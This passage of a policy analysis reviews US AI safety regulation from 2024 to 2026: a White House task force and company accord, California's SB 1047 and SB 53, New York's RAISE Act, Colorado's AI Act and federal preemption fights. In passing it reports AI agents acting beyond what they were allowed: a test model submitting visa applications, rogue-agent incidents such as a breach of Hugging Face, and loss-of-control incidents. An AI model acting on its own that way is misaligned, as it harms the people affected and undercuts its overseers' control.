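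The second is a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, in which users get around a model's safeguards. Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, is in charge of building it. The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports or a failure to take responsibility, but no new laws or rules came up at the meeting. With a wide reporting system, the government could still learn about near misses that California's law mostly leaves out.

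On December 3 the task force and the six companies added dates to the accord. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
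| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance |

The companies will therefore have auditors more than a year before Illinois starts to require audits. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the accord has no penalties for missing a date. The Federal Trade Commission can sometimes treat a broken public promise as deception, but it would have to show that the promise was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them, which would be difficult with a pledge about board meetings.

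Trump's remarks in November fit this approach better than the word "hoax" does. Early in the month he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Bloomberg reported that on November 19 he told foreign leaders, "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The two statements are compatible if "guardrails" means arrangements that companies accept and "regulation" means duties that a government can enforce. On that reading, the administration now asks developers to do much of what safety advocates want, but its position on compelling them has barely changed. The arrangement will probably hold while companies value the White House's goodwill more than the time they lose to a review, but it offers little protection if a company decides otherwise or a president loses interest.

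### Why did the White House change course?

The security agencies' alarm about hacking best explains the June order. According to a law firm's note on Mondaq, the catalyst was Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. Anthropic said its model had found thousands of such flaws, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The order's contents support this explanation, since its model reviews deal only with cyber capabilities and it lets the head of the NSA decide which models matter. An administration responding to general fears of AI would probably have included biological weapons or loss of control. The agencies were still concerned in early December, when, Hashim and colleagues report, the NSA urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography after disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic.

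The rogue-agent incidents explain the task force's actions in October much better than they explain the earlier policy changes. That month, the task force started to build a reporting system for such incidents and asked for advice on controlling models. The incidents can't explain the June order, because OpenAI didn't disclose the Hugging Face breach until July, and they don't explain the completion of the testing framework in August, because Trump had set that deadline in June.

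Polls may have influenced White House policy by autumn. One that Hashim and colleagues cited in September found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and that 17% of Trump voters and 17% of Harris voters thought this "almost certain to happen". But AI ranked only 22nd among the issues that voters considered most important, and Trump still called the danger a hoax. Republicans in close races may have put more pressure on him than the polls did. Senator Susan Collins of Maine called for balancing AI's promise with its risks, and Mike Rogers, a Senate candidate in Michigan, wanted to slow AI down.

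Company leaders pushed the White House in both directions. Calls from the industry apparently delayed the May order, while the September appeals for a slowdown first provoked Trump and then led to a meeting with him. He announced the task force the week after, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. An accord allowed the companies to show that they were acting on their own warnings, and Trump to respond to those warnings without asking Congress for a law.

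The election result came too late to explain either the accord or the task force, though the prospect of losing Congress may have encouraged both. The result could have influenced the December deadlines, which came a month after the vote. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centers were a major factor in their choice of candidate. Democrats promised to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House, and Senator Ed Markey suggested that Congress would issue many subpoenas. From January, Democratic committee chairs can demand any parts of the testing framework that are still secret, although the administration may refuse to hand over classified material.

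## What happened to the state safety bills?

While the federal government relied on voluntary agreements with companies, several states tried to impose legal requirements. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the safety bill SB 1047 in 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, in 2025. New York enacted the RAISE Act and then removed its strictest requirement. Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems, delayed it, and replaced it before it took effect.

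### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing. It also covered versions of these models retrained ("fine-tuned") with at least 3 × 10^25 further operations costing over $10 million. The most advanced models of the time used roughly a tenth of the 10^26 threshold, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

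Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy the developer controlled. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or materially help cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The bill would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026. The bill would also have required data center operators to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to cut them off.

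The attorney general could fine a developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that took $1 billion of computing, those limits would be $100 million and $300 million. The fines applied only if a violation had hurt someone, caused property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. But the attorney general could ask a court to order compliance even if none of these had happened.

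### How amendments changed it

An early version of the bill, preserved by LegiPlex, required developers to assess whether they could make a "positive safety determination" before training began. Legislators dropped this requirement, which would have been hard to meet because developers can't test a model before it exists.

The June 2024 version still required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk. The final bill required "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases, under which a court asks what a careful company would have done. Legislators also dropped a rule that developers publish uniform prices for access to their models, and a proposed Frontier Model Division, leaving a nine-member board. They replaced criminal penalties for false statements with civil ones. They made the bill stricter in one respect by moving the start of audits from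 2028 to 2026, though the audits became a yearly check and no longer provided a certificate that a developer needed before release.

The amendments won Anthropic's cautious support for the bill. Elon Musk also cautiously supported it, but Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists Google, Meta and OpenAI among the opponents. Among researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, backed the bill, while Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned that it would hurt academic and open research.

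### Which objections were accurate?

The bill's shutdown requirement covered only copies of a model under the developer's control, so it would not have put a kill switch in every open model, as some opponents claimed. The claim that it would crush startups was also mostly wrong, because few startups can spend $100 million on one training run. The bill did not create a licensing system either. It required developers to judge their own models' safety, but they did not need an official's approval to release them.

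The bill would have created new liability, as critics complained, but only the state could have sued under it for harm that a model caused. People harmed by a model would have had to rely on existing law.

Open-weight developers had the strongest case against the bill. It required the original developer to take reasonable care to prevent harm from some altered copies of its model as well as from the model itself. The Assembly committee supported the bill but doubted that this was possible. The committee cited a leaked estimate that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's own advice that a model's behavior starts to change after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000, or one part in 65 million. A stranger could therefore change a model's behavior with very little training, while the original developer stayed responsible until the retraining reached almost a third of the bill's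 main threshold.

The bill's final wording made this even less clear. Read literally, it counted a fine-tuned model as an altered copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would have excluded nearly all fine-tuned models. That looks like a drafting mistake, but a court would have had to decide what the legislature meant, so Meta could not have known its responsibilities from the text alone.

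### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he rejected two of the opponents' broader arguments: that there was no problem to solve and that California should not regulate national security risks. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

He first objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored where people used a system and would hold a large model to strict standards even for basic tasks. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

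The point about small models is sound, but a law that covered them would have burdened the startups that many opponents said they were defending. The point about context applies better to a hiring program than to a general-purpose model. A model that mostly writes emails may also be able to help someone make a weapon, and its developer can't tell in advance which customer will ask for that help.

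The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that the bill mostly required companies to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it. This understates the bill, which also barred companies from releasing some models and required them to be able to shut models down. The bill Newsom signed in 2025 used the same size threshold of 10^26 operations, which is a better reason to doubt that the threshold decided his veto.

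### What SB 53 kept and dropped

Newsom asked a group of academics to recommend a different approach. Li, who had opposed SB 1047, co-led the group. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out the group's principle of "trust but verify", which meant letting companies design their own precautions while giving outsiders enough information to check them. Wiener already had a modest bill, SB 53, to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster. In July 2025 he added transparency requirements based on the group's work (Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Newsom signed the bill on September 29, exactly a year after the veto.

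SB 53 kept the published safety plan, incident reports and whistleblower protections. Unlike SB 1047, it also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, usually every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models (*What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*). This matters because companies often use their strongest models themselves before anyone else can.

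SB 53 dropped three features of SB 1047 that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) singled out as having drawn criticism: new liability, shutdown capabilities and identity checks on cloud customers. It also dropped the requirement for outside audits and the ban on releasing a dangerous model. The maximum fine fell from a share of the training cost to $1 million per violation, which is 1% of what SB 1047 allowed for a first violation involving a model that cost $1 billion to train.

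Two late changes also made the bill easier for companies to accept. According to MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again*, legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust the threshold and let the Office of Emergency Services accept equally strict federal incident reporting rules in place of California's. The second change suited OpenAI, which wanted a single federal standard and welcomed the law as a path toward one. Meta called the law a positive step. Anthropic had already argued that transparency could be a "low-cost, high-impact" way to gather evidence. The companies may still have objected to SB 1047, since SB 53 removed most of what they disliked about it.

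Some supporters of regulation thought too little remained. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the law a good first step but pointed out that it does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it discovers in a model already on sale. The company must follow its published plan, which it writes itself.

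### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Its sponsors were State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, whose 2026 run for Congress became a test of the AI industry's political spending. The bill applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Like SB 1047, it barred them from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

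Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it soon afterward, as the state's governors often do. The amendments became law in March 2026. They removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. They also replaced most of the original text with duties modeled on SB 53 and adopted that law's $500 million revenue test.

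New York kept or added some stricter features, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's law, SB 24-205, concerns unfair decisions more than disasters. The law firm Foley (2024) contrasted it with California's SB 1047, since Colorado regulated AI by its use and California by the size of the model. The Colorado law covered systems that played a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care, education, and legal or government services. It could apply to a landlord who used a simple program to score applicants, but might not apply to the developer of a frontier model.

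Developers and users of such systems had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". A developer had to document its system's limits and known risks. A business that used the system had to run a risk management program, assess the system every year, tell people it was using AI and explain unfavorable decisions. People could correct wrong data and, where possible, appeal to a human. Only the attorney general could enforce the law.

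Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act in May 2024 but asked legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. Businesses and consumer groups couldn't agree on how to divide responsibility between developers and users. At a special session in August 2025, legislators gave up on a compromise and delayed the law until June 30, 2026.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado in federal court in April 2026, arguing that the law violated the First Amendment by pressing developers to make their models express the state's views on fairness. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintended disparities between groups but exempted efforts to increase diversity. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law while the legislature worked on a replacement.

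In May 2026 the legislature passed that replacement, SB 26-189, and Polis signed it. The new law repealed the duty of care against discrimination, the risk management programs and the yearly assessments. It kept notices to the public, explanations of unfavorable decisions, and the rights to correct data and ask for human review. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. The original duties never applied to anyone, and their repeal left the court with little of the dispute to decide.

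Colorado's retreat is weak evidence about frontier AI laws. The original act would have covered thousands of ordinary businesses, which gave it many more opponents than a law for a handful of AI companies, and the constitutional arguments against it concerned discrimination. But in Colorado, as in California and New York, the duties to inform people outlasted the duties to prevent harm.

| Provision | Where legislators proposed it | Result by early December 2026 |
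|---|---|---|
| Safety determination before training | Early SB 1047 | Removed before the final vote |
| Ability to shut a model down | SB 1047 | Vetoed; left out of SB 53 |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | SB 1047, RAISE Act | Vetoed in California; removed in New York |
| Yearly outside audit | SB 1047 | Vetoed; left out of SB 53 |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | SB 1047 | Vetoed; left out of SB 53 |
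| Published safety plan | SB 1047, SB 53, RAISE Act | Enacted in California and New York |
| Incident reports | SB 1047, SB 53, RAISE Act | Enacted in California and New York |
| Whistleblower protection | SB 1047, SB 53 | Enacted in California |
| Duty of care against discrimination | Colorado, 2024 | Enacted, delayed and repealed before it applied |
| Notice, explanation and human review | Colorado, 2024 | Kept in the 2026 replacement |

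### SB 53's first year

SB 53 is the only one of these laws with any record of compliance, and it has applied for less than a year. The first public accusation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its published plan required for a model so capable at hacking. OpenAI replied that the group had misread an ambiguous passage and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods. The dispute exposed a weakness in letting companies write the plans that bind them, since a vague plan is harder to violate. No well-known case exists of the attorney general seeking a penalty under the law.

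According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), it is unclear whether any of the past year's rogue-agent incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, met SB 53's reporting threshold. Much of what the public knows about them came from companies that chose to disclose it.

SB 1047 would probably have handled the Hugging Face breach better. It would have required a report within 72 hours of any incident that "demonstrably increases the risk" of a critical harm, including one in which a model acted on its own without a user's request. OpenAI could have disputed whether the breach increased that risk, but it could not have argued that the breach was exempt because no one was killed or injured. The bill's definition of an incident covered models in training and internal use as well as those on sale.

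*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by the Carnegie Endowment and outside researchers on how to carry out SB 53, defends the law as a way to produce evidence for later rules. It also concludes that California must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized summaries of the reports it receives, which may let the public judge how much information is reaching the government.

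### California's new proposals

In September 2026 California added two laws on AI auditing, neither of which requires developers to hire an auditor. SB 813 lets the state approve private bodies that assess AI models. A company that is sued can cite such an assessment in its defense, but the assessment doesn't settle the case (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). This gives companies much less reason to seek one than the protection from lawsuits that Dean Ball had proposed. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors from 2029. OpenAI supported both bills. Albergotti (2026), in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, doubted that such laws could keep up, because models have become so complex that evaluators need other AI models to analyze them.

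On September 18 Newsom ordered state agencies to study tougher measures. The resulting report came out two months later, and the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes it. The report recommends that the state set minimum safety standards and require independent checks throughout training, development and release. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input.

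These powers go further than those in SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed. That bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but the state would have needed a court order to force a shutdown. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, called the states the best hope for quick and decisive action, since Congress was slow and the White House unpredictable. Newsom leaves office in January, but they report that his successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to start working on the recommendations with the legislature that month.

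Legislators introduced the first bills on December 7. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would place state-assigned evaluators inside large developers and let the Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders. Developers would have 24 hours to report a serious incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk, and the bill's definition of a serious incident would cover the loss-of-control incidents of 2026. AB 1 would also lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). David Sacks complained that Anthropic's draft would reach much smaller companies, and AB 1's lower threshold could draw the same complaint. The bill's heaviest duties would apply only to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research. Unlike SB 53's revenue test, this spending test would cover a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has nothing to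 sell.

State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27 is more drastic. It would require monthly reports on how developers divide their computing power between research, safety and serving customers, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). The state could limit the share that goes to frontier research, set a minimum for safety work, and delay the use of new models to automate AI research. Mowshowitz supports both bills but expects good objections to SB 27. He says he would not have endorsed it a year earlier, for fear that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. He reports that some OpenAI employees support the bills, though one of them worries that a company could meet a limit on research's share of computing power by expanding its customer business instead of slowing its research. The wider package includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving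 AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

Even if the legislature moves fast, the new duties may come late. Moses explains that California laws usually take effect the following January, so a bill passed in 2027 would apply from 2028. An earlier start would generally require a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Newsweek quotes Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which sponsors both bills, warning that full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027.

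## Should one federal law replace state AI laws?

Congress has the power to replace state AI laws with a national one, and many opponents of AI safety rules have asked it to. The Senate rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025, and Congress left a similar measure out of a defense bill that December. A year later, the newest federal safety bills would let states keep stricter rules.

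### How federal law overrides state law

Preemption rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, under which a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law. Preemption is *express* when a federal statute specifies which state laws it overrides, and the wording determines whether the statute sets a floor or a ceiling for state rules. For example, if Congress required developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, California could still demand reports within 24 hours if the federal rule were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling.

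A federal statute can also override state laws without mentioning them. *Field* preemption applies when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left no room for the states. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that only the federal government may regulate the radiation safety of nuclear plants, though it let California block new plants for economic reasons. No federal statute regulates AI as thoroughly as nuclear safety.

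*Conflict* preemption applies when a company can't obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. In 2000 the Supreme Court threw out a lawsuit that faulted Honda for selling a car without a driver's airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety devices. If Congress passed a light AI law, a court might similarly conclude that Congress meant to let developers choose their own precautions, and strike down a state law that took that choice away. To avoid this, states need Congress to say in the statute that they may set stricter rules.

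Congress can also offer states money with conditions attached. In 1984 it withheld a small share of highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol, and the Supreme Court upheld the condition. The Court set a limit in 2012, when it ruled that Congress could not threaten to take away all of a state's existing Medicaid money for refusing to expand the program. That money was typically more than a tenth of a state's budget. A condition on a grant doesn't cancel any state law, because a state can turn down the money.

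The last route, a court challenge under the "dormant" Commerce Clause, needs no action by Congress. Courts infer from Congress's constitutional power over interstate trade that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden that trade far more than the local benefits justify. Some opponents of state AI laws hope to use this doctrine, but in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. California's frontier law treats developers from every state alike, and several of the largest have their headquarters in California, so a challenge would be difficult.

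### The case against a patchwork

MultiState's *Congress’ Plan to Break Up the Patchwork of State AI Laws* (2025) counted 1,009 AI bills across all 50 states by May of that year. Most bills fail, and states enacted only about 100 AI measures in 2025, but a company that sells nationwide has to track every bill while it is pending.

The duties differ most for companies that use AI to make decisions about people. An employer that uses AI to screen job applicants in New York City must have an independent auditor check the software for bias every year and must notify applicants ten business days in advance. Illinois forbids employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, even if nobody intended it. Texas's AI act forbids only intentional discrimination, and under the act an unequal effect isn't enough to prove intent. Starting in January 2027, Colorado will require companies to explain unfavorable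 decisions. An employer can obey all of these laws, but it needs a lawyer to work out how, and a startup selling the software has to design it to meet the strictest combination of rules.

Hodan Omaar of ITIF made this argument against an early version of the Texas bill, saying that discrimination laws already apply to AI and that the bill would "add a third layer of regulation" to the federal and state ones (Fortune, 2025). Texas later passed a much narrower version. *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork*, by the startup lobbying group Engine, objects to a bill that would have required outside audits by 2030 and let several state and city offices enforce it. Engine points out that there is no established market of auditors and there are no long-settled standards, and that separate enforcers might interpret the same words differently.

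Supporters of a national law also complain that a few state legislatures end up governing everyone. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate, because they are unlikely to build a separate model for each state. A person in Ohio would then live under rules written by California and Illinois legislators they can't vote for. Ohioans would be affected whether those rules delayed a useful model or prevented a disaster, which is one reason to think Congress should make the choice. The federal government also has classified information and expert testers that no state can match.

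### How much do the frontier laws conflict?

The complaint about a patchwork is much weaker for the frontier laws. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) compares the California, New York and Illinois statutes provision by provision. All three share a compute threshold, a revenue test, a definition of catastrophic risk and the same core duties to publish and report. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls New York's alignment with California an example of the "Sacramento Effect".

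The remaining differences add work for developers, but no state's law forbids what another's requires. A developer that reports an incident within 72 hours, as New York and Illinois require, also meets California's 15-day deadline, though it has to send the report to a different agency in each state. Illinois also requires an audit, payment of a share of the state's administrative costs, and a disclosure statement that a large developer must file before it develops or deploys a frontier model.

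Congress could remove some of the duplication without preempting state laws. KPMG notes that New York and Illinois, like California, accept equally strict federal incident reporting rules in place of their own. A single federal office could therefore receive incident reports in place of three state ones as soon as Congress created it.

Opponents have a better argument about the future. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York's regulators can write new rules themselves, while California's officials can only recommend changed definitions to the legislature. The two laws could therefore diverge even if neither legislature acted. California's proposed AB 1 would make them diverge faster, because it has a lower compute threshold and a shorter reporting deadline. Michigan and Massachusetts also have frontier bills, and CSIS finds that Michigan's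 would require outside evaluation while Massachusetts's would leave it optional.

### States as a safeguard

If Congress had overridden the state frontier AI laws in December 2026 without passing anything else, no American statute would have required developers to publish safety plans or report incidents. Only the developers' voluntary agreements with the White House would have remained. The effect of preemption therefore depends heavily on what the federal government puts in place of the state laws.

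States can also try out rules on a smaller scale. CSIS describes them as test beds, where the heaviest proposals failed and the more modest ones became law. Illinois will learn whether anyone can properly audit a frontier developer before Congress has to decide whether to require audits nationally. Colorado repealed its discrimination duties before they applied to anyone, so a mistake there did much less harm than a federal one might have. This argument has limits, because a state that regulates a worldwide product doesn't confine the effects to itself, as it would when trying out a new school timetable.

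Even some free-market thinkers now accept the states' approach. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

Mortgage regulation before the 2008 financial crisis shows the risk of removing state rules too early. In 2004 a federal bank regulator exempted national banks from many state laws against predatory mortgages, arguing that banks needed uniform rules. This stopped some states from acting at a time when the federal government was doing little. After the crisis, Congress restricted the regulator's power to grant such exemptions. The exemption didn't cause the crisis by itself, because lenders it didn't cover also made bad loans.

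States can keep passing their own laws while Congress argues over preemption, as happened with privacy. In 2022 a House committee approved a national privacy bill by 53 votes to 2, but it never reached the floor, partly because Californians feared it would weaken their state's law. About 20 states now have general privacy laws. People who dislike having different rules in each state and people who distrust Congress can both cite this history to support their view.

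### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans added a moratorium to President Trump's budget bill. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, but it exempted general laws that treated AI like other technology. It would not have replaced the state laws with federal requirements.

The budget bill was attractive because the Senate could pass it through reconciliation, a procedure that requires only a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most legislation needs. But the Senate's Byrd rule excludes provisions that aren't mainly about the budget. Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, told reporters that the moratorium sounded like "a policy change" and was unlikely to survive, according to Fortune (2025).

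Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee therefore made compliance with the moratorium a condition of funding from the federal broadband program, known as BEAD, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* explains. The program was worth about $42 billion, and rural states badly wanted their share. After the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, questioned the text, Cruz narrowed the condition to $500 million in new money. The change helped with the Byrd rule but weakened the moratorium, because a large state such as California could refuse its part of the $500 million and keep its laws.

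State officials of both parties objected. Forty attorneys general signed a letter against the House version in May, and 17 Republican governors asked the Senate to drop the moratorium in June. Marsha Blackburn then agreed with Cruz to shorten it to five years and exempt laws on children's safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses. But a state could have kept those laws only if they didn't place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, which would have given companies grounds to sue in almost every case. Blackburn withdrew from the deal less than 24 hours after announcing it, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*

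On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 for Blackburn's amendment to remove the moratorium, according to TCAI's *AI Legislative Update* (2025). Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against it. The margin exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium. Once the compromise had collapsed, Cruz and his allies had nothing to gain from losing a close vote, and Cruz voted for the amendment too.

### The defense bill

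Supporters of preemption soon tried again. By September 2025 the moratorium was again under discussion in Congress, MultiState reported. In November House leaders looked for a way to add preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy every year. Congress almost always passes that act, so members often attach measures to it that would struggle to pass on their own. Trump publicly called for one federal standard.

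The plan failed for much the same reasons as the moratorium. Many Democrats and some Republicans refused to override state laws without knowing what would replace them, and state officials again campaigned against the plan. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded in early December that the defense bill wasn't the right place for it, and the final text left it out. Trump turned to an executive order within days.

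### The December 2025 order

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that favors limited government, the order aimed for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of 50 different ones, and gave most agencies until March 11, 2026 to act. Only the Justice Department met that deadline.

| Part of the order | What it required | Result by June 2026 |
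|---|---|---|
| Litigation task force | The Justice Department must challenge unlawful state AI laws in court | Set up on January 9; the department joined xAI's suit against Colorado in April |
| List of state laws | The Commerce Department must identify "onerous" laws | Overdue |
| Broadband money | Commerce must make states with onerous laws ineligible for leftover BEAD funds | Notice overdue |
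| Federal disclosure standard | The Federal Communications Commission must consider a standard that would override state ones | Waiting for Commerce's list |
| Draft legislation | White House advisers must recommend a preemptive federal law | Published on March 20 |

Other steps in the order depend on the list. Commerce can't easily deny a state money for having an onerous law until it has identified which laws are onerous. The communications regulator's deadline also runs from the list's publication.

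The order's exceptions apply only to the legislation it asks the president's advisers to recommend. The advisers are not to propose overriding state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure, or a state government's own purchase and use of AI. The exceptions don't stop the task force from suing over a child safety law, although such a suit would be politically awkward.

An executive order can't cancel a state law because the Supremacy Clause gives priority to the Constitution, treaties and federal statutes, not executive orders. Congress also hasn't given any agency a general power over AI safety that an order could direct it to use. The task force can sue, but a judge will strike down a state law only if it conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. Congress also controls spending, so an agency needs some basis in a grant program's statute to add conditions about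 a state's AI laws.

The frontier laws may be most vulnerable under the First Amendment. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation, because the state was compelling them to speak on controversial subjects. A developer could argue that requiring it to publish its views on catastrophic risk does the same. California could reply that a safety plan is closer to a factory's report on hazardous chemicals. KPMG wrote in August 2026 that it was still unclear whether the administration would challenge any of the three frontier laws.

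The threat of lawsuits and lost grants could still discourage states from legislating, but it didn't stop the two states that were furthest along. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later in December 2025, and Illinois enacted a stricter law the following July. When the Illinois bill passed, Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* argued that opponents of regulation had spent a year blocking federal AI laws and had ended up with state laws instead.

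### From a federal ceiling to a federal floor

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It offered the states' critics a more serious bargain than the moratorium. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the bill would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them. In return, large developers would have federal duties close to California's, with fines of up to $1 million a day. Trahan's office said the three state frontier laws would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could still enforce the standards. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists the need for uniformity among the sponsors' reasons.

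The distinction between developing and using a model is not always clear. A state that required chatbots to refuse to discuss suicide methods with children would be regulating use, but a company might have to train the model differently to comply. Courts would have to decide whether such a law counted as regulating development or use.

Groups on several sides criticized the draft. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the states' minimum standards into a federal maximum. The consumer group Public Citizen, quoted in Gizmodo, objected that the bill relied on federal testing and oversight frameworks that "do not yet exist". The Washington Examiner reported that industry and labor groups also opposed the draft.

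Obernolte and Trahan introduced a reworked version in July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which would still override some state laws. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) suggested that it could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September.

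The Senate moved no faster. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would override state laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block releases. Safety advocates would find this harder to refuse than the moratorium, since it would give them much of what SB 1047 would have given them. But on September 16, at least 18 groups, including Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders asking for a strong federal floor instead (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They wanted the government, not the companies, to set binding standards, and opposed giving up strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

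Other senators had narrower or more drastic proposals. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, counted three bills with no timetable for a vote: Louisiana Republican John Kennedy's planned kill switch bill, Josh Hawley's safety bill, and Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bill to ban superintelligence. In October, some Democrats feared that Republicans would push through a bill to preempt state AI laws after the election but before the new Congress met, according to Hashim and Irwin.

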